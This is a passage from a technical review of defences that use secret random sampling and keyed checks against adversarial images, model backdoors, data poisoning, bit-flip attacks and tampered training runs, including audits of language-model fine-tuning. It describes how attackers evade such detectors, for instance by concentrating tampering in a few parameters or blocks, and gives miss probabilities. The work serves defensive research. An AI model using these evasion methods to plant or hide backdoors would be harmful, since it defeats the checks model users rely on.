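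The attack worked better with 100 simulated detectors than with 50. Overall it was about as effective as attacking the full detector, though it was always less effective against the detector of median filtering. Chen and colleagues conclude that random selection improves security even against this more elaborate attack. That seems fair, because knowing about the defence helped the attacker little. But the attack was still improving when the experiment stopped at 100 detectors, and the researchers left other strategies, such as targeting the k features that seem most important, for later work.

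Barni and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about the randomisation, so they measured only how well attacks on the original detector transferred to the randomised one. In detecting median filtering, a detector using ten randomly selected features out of 1,728 was right on 45% of the images attacked with FGSM, compared with 4% for the detector using all the features. Without an attack, its accuracy was 93%, compared with 99% for the full detector. Against PGD, the full detector was already right 82% of the time, and random selection didn't improve on that.

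A second, deeper network was even less vulnerable to transfer. With retraining alone, a detector using all 3,200 of the network's features correctly classified 90% of resized images attacked with PGD and 85% of median-filtered ones.

### Detectors that change more from draw to draw

The best evidence that a secret draw can stop an attacker who expects it comes from backdoor detection. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe a detector called MNTD, which judges a model by its outputs. The defender prepares and uses it like this:

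1. Train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones with a wide variety of triggers. This takes a small clean dataset, about 2% of the full training data in the experiments.
2. Give each model the same ten inputs, called queries, and record the outputs.
3. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to recognise backdoored models from these outputs. Adjust the queries at the same time to make the outputs more informative.
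4. Run the queries on the model under suspicion and let the meta-classifier score its outputs.

Xu and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. MNTD averaged 97% on models whose makers had not tried to evade it. But an attacker who knew the queries and the meta-classifier could include the suspicion score in the training loss, and the resulting models always escaped detection.

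In MNTD-robust, the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights and tunes only the queries to suit them. The defender can redraw the weights for each task, or use one draw for a whole batch of models as long as it stays secret. Redrawing takes fairly little compute, because the defender can reuse the 4,096 training models, which take about 14 hours to produce on one graphics card. Training the meta-classifier took about two minutes.

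The informed attacker in the test knew everything except which random weights the defender had drawn. It drew its own random weights, tuned queries to them and trained backdoored models to pass the resulting copy of the detector. The table gives the AUC (%) for each task. A local trigger occupies a small part of the input, and a blended trigger covers all of it.

| Task and trigger | MNTD, no evasion | MNTD-robust, no evasion | MNTD-robust, informed attacker |
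|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | 99.8 | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, blended | 100.0 | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, local | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.5 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Spoken commands, local | 99.9 | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 99.8 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Electricity use, local | 98.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| Electricity use, blended | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews, local | 89.2 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

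The average under attack is 89%. The attacker trained its models to pass a detector of the same kind with a known draw, so much of the remaining protection must come from the attacker not knowing the defender's draw.

With an AUC of 89%, the detector still ranks a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one pair in nine, which is poor for a system that has to accept or reject individual models. The attacker also prepared for only one draw, and might well do better by training against the average of 50 or 100, as in the image experiment. The AUC of MNTD-robust fell on all nine tasks when the attacker tried to evade it. Xu and colleagues remark that attempts at evasion sometimes made a backdoor easier to detect, but that is true only on two tasks and only in comparison with the original MNTD.

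#### Families of detectors

MNTD-robust gives the defender a different detector with each draw. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) makes a general case for this approach. It starts with a detector that catches 99.9% of manipulated images. An attacker with an offline copy can generate 5,000 manipulated images, test them all and submit only the five or so that the copy misses, which the real detector will also miss.

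To prevent this, they recommend making a very large family of detectors and picking one or more at random for each input. The detectors have to be reasonably accurate and take few resources to produce. They also must not be highly correlated, or an image that fools one will fool many others.

Fisher and colleagues built detectors called neural fingerprints, each of which averages the activity of a small random set of neurons in an image classifier. They keep a set only if its average differs enough between clean and manipulated images of the same class. By combining many fingerprints, they achieved near-perfect detection with few false alarms on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SPP has no comparable step for discarding uninformative subsets.

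The test of training data by Cheng and colleagues is a simple example of a random family whose members differ. It builds on the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two samples to judge whether they come from the same distribution. One demonstration compared a million values from a bell curve centred on zero with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The two samples were clearly different, but the p-value was 0.99, so the test found no sign of a difference. This happened because the extreme values at the two ends balanced each other.

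Cheng and colleagues upset this balance by putting both samples through secret random polynomials before comparing them. A polynomial that turns both −15 and 15 into large positive numbers moves all the poisoned values to the same end, where the test easily detects them. The main experiments used nine polynomials, samples of 50 values and 1,000 simulations per setting. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned data, and the polynomials did not noticeably affect the results for unpoisoned data. Some polynomials leave the extremes at opposite ends and don't help, so the designer has to choose the family of polynomials carefully.

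*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate image detector that gives every pixel value its own secret bit. The detector scales each value to a whole number, then rounds it down to the nearest prime if the bit is 0 and up if it is 1. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares the image's neighbours after this rounding with its neighbours in a neural network's internal representation. A small manipulation can move the image far in the network's representation but only slightly in the rounded version, and this mismatch reveals the manipulation. Kaul and colleagues report strong results against many attacks, including adaptive ones. However, their guarantee that rounding absorbs small enough changes holds for any choice of bits, so it doesn't show how much the secrecy contributes.

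## Whether harm confined to a few parameters escapes the sample

If an attacker does all its damage in a handful of parameters, even a secret, freshly drawn sample may contain none of them, and the server then has nothing to detect. This worry is realistic, since *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers in federated learning can confine their poisoning to a small part of the network.

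### The chance of a complete miss

Suppose the server checks a random share f of the parameters and the attacker has altered m of them. Each altered parameter has a chance of 1 − f of being outside the sample. If the model has far more than m parameters, these chances are almost independent, so the probability of missing all m is about

(1 − f)ᵐ

The true figure is slightly lower, because when one altered parameter is left out, its place in the sample goes to another.

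| Altered parameters, m | 1% checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The size of the model doesn't affect the odds as long as the server checks the same share of parameters. In a model with a billion parameters, DnC's 10,000 coordinates would be only 0.001% of the total, and if an attacker altered 500 parameters, the server would miss all of them 99.5% of the time. For changes spread over the whole model, by contrast, the number of parameters checked mattered more than the share.

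Redrawing the sample each round helps here too. A client that alters the same 100 parameters in ten rounds has a 0.004% chance of escaping ten fresh samples of 1%. But it has a 37% chance of getting its first model through, and one accepted model may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Hitting an altered parameter is not the same as noticing it

In the earlier million-parameter model, honest submissions typically differ from the reference by 0.01 per parameter, which gives an overall distance of 10. The server accepts distances up to 11. Suppose an attacker matches the reference everywhere except in 500 parameters and shifts each of those by 0.4, forty times the usual difference. The overall distance is then 0.4 × √500, or about 8.9, so the server accepts the model even if it checks every parameter.

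If the server checks a random 1% of the parameters, the ordinary distance over those 10,000 parameters is 1, so the limit becomes 1.1. The sample contains about five altered parameters on average, which produce a distance of 0.89. Exceeding the limit takes at least eight, which happens in about 13% of draws, even though 99.3% of draws contain at least one. Checking half of the model is worse, because the distance then practically never exceeds the limit for a sample that size, even though the sample contains about 250 altered parameters.

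A statistical check therefore has to sample enough altered parameters to move the score, while an exact check, which compares each sampled value with a known correct one, has to sample only one. In this example, an exact check would catch the attacker in 99.3% of draws with the same 1% sample.

This is the main argument for combining hidden sampling with exact checks and commitments. With that combination, the miss formula limits the chance of a missed detection for any f and m, a kind of guarantee that SPP lacks. The practice is much older than federated learning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, trace it to a 1999 scheme for auditing programs on remote computers and to later volunteer-computing projects, which slipped in tasks with known answers to catch cheats. But somebody has to know the correct value or be able to recompute it.

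### Models whose correct parameters are known

The easiest case is a finished model that its owner already trusts, but that someone could alter in memory while it is in use. One method, Rowhammer, changes bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten well-chosen bit flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%. A random 1% sample of the network's parameters would miss all the altered ones 90% of the time.

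Their defence, RADAR, checks every parameter and keeps secret how it combines them:

1. It divides each layer into groups of parameters that lie a fixed distance apart. The distance can be secret and can differ between layers.
2. It adds up each group, with a secret key deciding which parameters to add and which to subtract.
3. It stores two bits of each sum, the ones worth 128 and 256, in on-chip memory that the attacker is assumed unable to reach. These bits are the group's signature.
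4. Whenever the processor loads the parameters, it recomputes the signatures. If one has changed, it sets the whole group to zero.

The secret signs matter because two changes can cancel. Suppose a group contains the 8-bit parameters 3, −5, 10 and 2, which add up to 10. Flipping the top bit of a parameter changes it by 128. An attacker who flips the top bits of −5 and 10 turns them into 123 and −118, and the sum is still 10. If the key subtracts the third parameter, the same attack moves the sum from −10 to 246, and the signature changes. A cancelling pair still goes undetected if the key gives both parameters the same sign, which happens half the time. The secret spacing also makes it hard for an attacker to find two parameters in the same group.

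RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of ten bit flips per attack on ResNet-18. Zeroing the affected groups brought accuracy back to 66% with groups of 128 and 61% with groups of 512. The larger groups needed only 5.6 KB for signatures and added less than 2% to the running time, compared with about 10% for a standard error-detecting code. Since checking every group takes so little storage and time, there is little reason to check only a sample.

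Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the scheme but not the key or the spacing, and who adds ten more flips to cancel the first ten. On a smaller network, detection dropped sharply when each group contained neighbouring parameters, but stayed near its usual level when each group's parameters were spread out. The attacker can also avoid top bits, but then needs about 30 flips to do comparable damage, and a third signature bit detects those. The key is a weaker point because it has only 16 bits per layer, or 65,536 possibilities, and if it never changes, it can become less effective over time, as a fixed secret subset can.

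*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also repairs the damage. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits, called parity, to each group of data so that a decoder can find and reverse a limited number of bit flips. SANAI protects only the highest bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the parity in the lowest bits of the other layers, so it uses no additional memory. A secret key determines how SANAI writes the parity and which parameters share a group.

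In one test, flipping 500 bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, about the same as random guessing. When neighbouring parameters shared a group, 22 groups had more than the four errors that the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the key scattered the parameters across groups, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. The attacker flipped the same bits both times, so the improvement came from the scattering, though a public scattering might have worked just as well.

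A test on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, isolates the effect of secrecy better. The attacker knew the code and tried to overload its groups. The undamaged model had a perplexity of 17.65 (higher means it predicts text less well). SANAI restored that perplexity every time when the attacker made up to 1,300 errors without the key, but 650 errors made with the key raised perplexity to 1,170. Only the attacker's knowledge of the key differed, and a comparison like this is still missing for SPP and DnC.

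SANAI also left damage outside the protected part of the model uncorrected. On ImageNet, with 10% of ResNet-18 protected, it corrected every protected group after 500 flips, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of flips in the other 90%. Rahaman and colleagues had chosen the protected 10% for its sensitivity, so a random 10% would probably not have done better.

### Newly trained models have no correct value

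RADAR and SANAI can only detect changes made to a model after its owner prepared it. If the model already had a backdoor by then, they would protect the backdoor too.

A newly trained model has no earlier copy to compare against. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating the training doesn't supply one, because two honest runs from different random starting values end with different parameters that are both valid. But given the saved starting state and the same data in the same order, anyone can repeat a few steps of training and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. An auditor can therefore check the computation almost exactly, even though the finished parameters can't be checked that way.

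### Recomputing random blocks of a training run

AFTUNE, the system that Jin and colleagues built, does this for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on their data. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the original model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes. The client hashes its own training data.
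2. The provider trains the model on its usual hardware. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps, and saves the values that enter and leave each block.
3. It sends the client hashes of those values, which commit it to them.
4. The client picks blocks at random and reveals its choice only after receiving the hashes.
5. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, loads the saved values for each chosen block. It checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results.

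The client never sees the parameters, so the method also works for proprietary models. Each block's output is the next block's input, which links every block back to the original model and the client's data.

If the provider corrupts k blocks and the client audits a share f, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If f is 10%, the chance is 10% for one corrupted block and 90% for 22. We use 22 because a published backdoor attack had 1,401 poisoned examples, which would fill at least 22 of the blocks that take in data.

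What counts is the number of blocks, not parameters. A provider that changes a million parameters within one block has corrupted only one block, so its best strategy is to squeeze the tampering into as few as possible. Jin and colleagues calculated these detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 2,048 examples with four layers and eight steps per block:

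| Tampering | Blocks audited | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, data-input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Replace every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Alter 20% of the parameters at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
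| Alter 10% of the parameters at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipped work is easy to catch because it affects many blocks. In the last row, the whole change fits into one block, so the chance of detection equals the share of blocks audited. Using two layers per block instead of four splits the change across two blocks and raises that chance to 74.9%.

The poisoned examples affect only two blocks, so auditing 10% of the input blocks would catch at least one of them just 19% of the time, not 97.8%. The higher figure makes sense if the client audits 10% of all blocks and picks only input blocks, which would cover about 85% of the input blocks. Auditing only input blocks is sensible against poisoned data, but it leaves later layers unchecked.

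#### Costs and rounding errors

With these block sizes, AFTUNE increased Llama's training time by 21%, from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds, and stored 146 GB of data. At that rate, a job with 100,000 examples would need about 7 terabytes of storage. These figures are for a simple training method. With AdamW, which is common for language models, training time increased by 33%.

Checking one block took 48 seconds in protected hardware. The run has roughly 130 blocks, so a full audit would take about an hour and three-quarters of processing, and a 10% audit about ten minutes. Several machines can share the work. Sampling saves far more time here than in SPP, where it saved milliseconds.

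Different processors round numbers differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies when recomputing results. Jin and colleagues looked for attacks that would fit within this tolerance. They found that harmful changes to parameters during training had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. When they audited a model's answers instead of its training, the tolerance needed for 16-bit arithmetic was large enough to allow harmful changes to intermediate values, so they recommend using at least 32-bit arithmetic when auditing answers.

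A tolerance on the overall difference also brings back an old weakness, since a single number can hide a deviation concentrated in a few coordinates, as Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *OVIG*. Their system also has the provider commit to its training record before anyone draws the parts to audit. It then compares gradients, which are used to adjust each parameter during training, and sets limits at several percentiles of the differences instead of one limit on their total size. Honest runs on different graphics cards exceeded the limits less than 0.5% of the time when the training settings stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when they changed. None of the tested attacks succeeded, including one designed to keep its changes within the limits.

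OVIG can also compare a random subset of gradient coordinates, much as SPP samples parameters. Like any sample, this subset can miss a deviation confined to very few coordinates.

### A statistical check and a spot-check on the same runs

SciCheck is useful because Nguyen and colleagues tried both kinds of check on the same submissions. In their setting, one scientist trains a model and another verifies the work. The statistical check compares summaries of the trainer's gradients with summaries from the verifier's own training run. The spot-check repeats ten random segments of 50 training steps each, starting from saved states. The main experiment covered 1,620 runs on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

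Some cheating scientists flipped the signs of random gradient entries. The statistical check caught this whenever they flipped 30% or more. When they flipped 10%, it caught none of the runs on two kinds of network and 29% of those on the third. The spot-check caught all of these runs, along with every run trained on poisoned labels.

Other cheats stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of their own genuine statistics. No statistical detector could recognise these runs. The best one ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The spot-check missed 31–49% of runs with a tenth of the training fabricated, 2–4% with three tenths, and none with half. These results fit the formula's predictions of 35%, 3% and 0.1% fairly well. To catch 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated, the verifier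 would need to check 29 segments, which would take a few seconds.

Concentrated tampering is much harder to catch. A scientist who plants a backdoor in one segment gets caught only if the verifier draws that segment, and the chance of that was between 1.5% and 12%, depending on the length of the run. An exact check doesn't raise that chance, and only ensures that the verifier detects the tampering if it draws the right segment.

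In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the commitments instead of building them, and they didn't test attackers who construct records to fool the recomputation. Their protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so someone could commit an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would fix that. Because of rounding, the full system rejected 4.4% of honest runs on one kind of network. It rejected none on the other two.

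### Federated clients and models without a training record

A federated server can't repeat a client's training, because the data never leaves the client. It could instead ask for evidence from protected hardware on the client's device. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes a system in which the device produces a signed record of which steps the training program took and whether any settings that should stay fixed changed. The server checks this record before it accepts the update. This check should expose a client that edits its parameters after training, but probably not one that runs the correct program on poisoned data.

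People who download a finished model from a public website usually have no record of its training, so they have to judge it by its parameters or its behaviour. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines only the parameters of LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of parameters that change how a large language model behaves. The detector computes 20 statistics from an adapter, including how strongly its changes concentrate in one direction, because backdoors tend to produce concentrated changes. In each of three model families, it correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned adapters in the test set.

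The detector scored perfectly on 150 poisoned adapters, but these used the same two kinds of trigger as the adapters it was trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also acknowledge that each new model family needs its own labelled examples and that they assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt. An attacker who knew about the detector might spread the change more widely to escape it. The researchers expect this to weaken the backdoor but leave the question open. Concentrating a change helps an attacker escape a sampled check, but an adapter's publisher faces no such check of its training, so a malicious publisher has less reason to concentrate the change.

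Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved a more general limit in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. For certain backdoors in image classifiers, no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the parameters. The proof assumes that sparse PCA, a well-studied problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is as hard as researchers believe. The limit applies to tests that make random choices, including those that score a hidden subset, and to tests that combine many public metrics.

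The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't give a detection rate for any particular model. In the experiments, three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. But the backdoored models lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy, which might alert a user who knew what accuracy to expect. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work more on methods that neutralise backdoors without first finding them, although ordinary fine-tuning did not do this reliably in their tests.

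Their result concerns people who have only the finished parameters. Someone with a hash of the clean model can still detect any later change to it. An auditor with a committed training record can still find the block where a provider introduced a backdoor, if the auditor recomputes that block.
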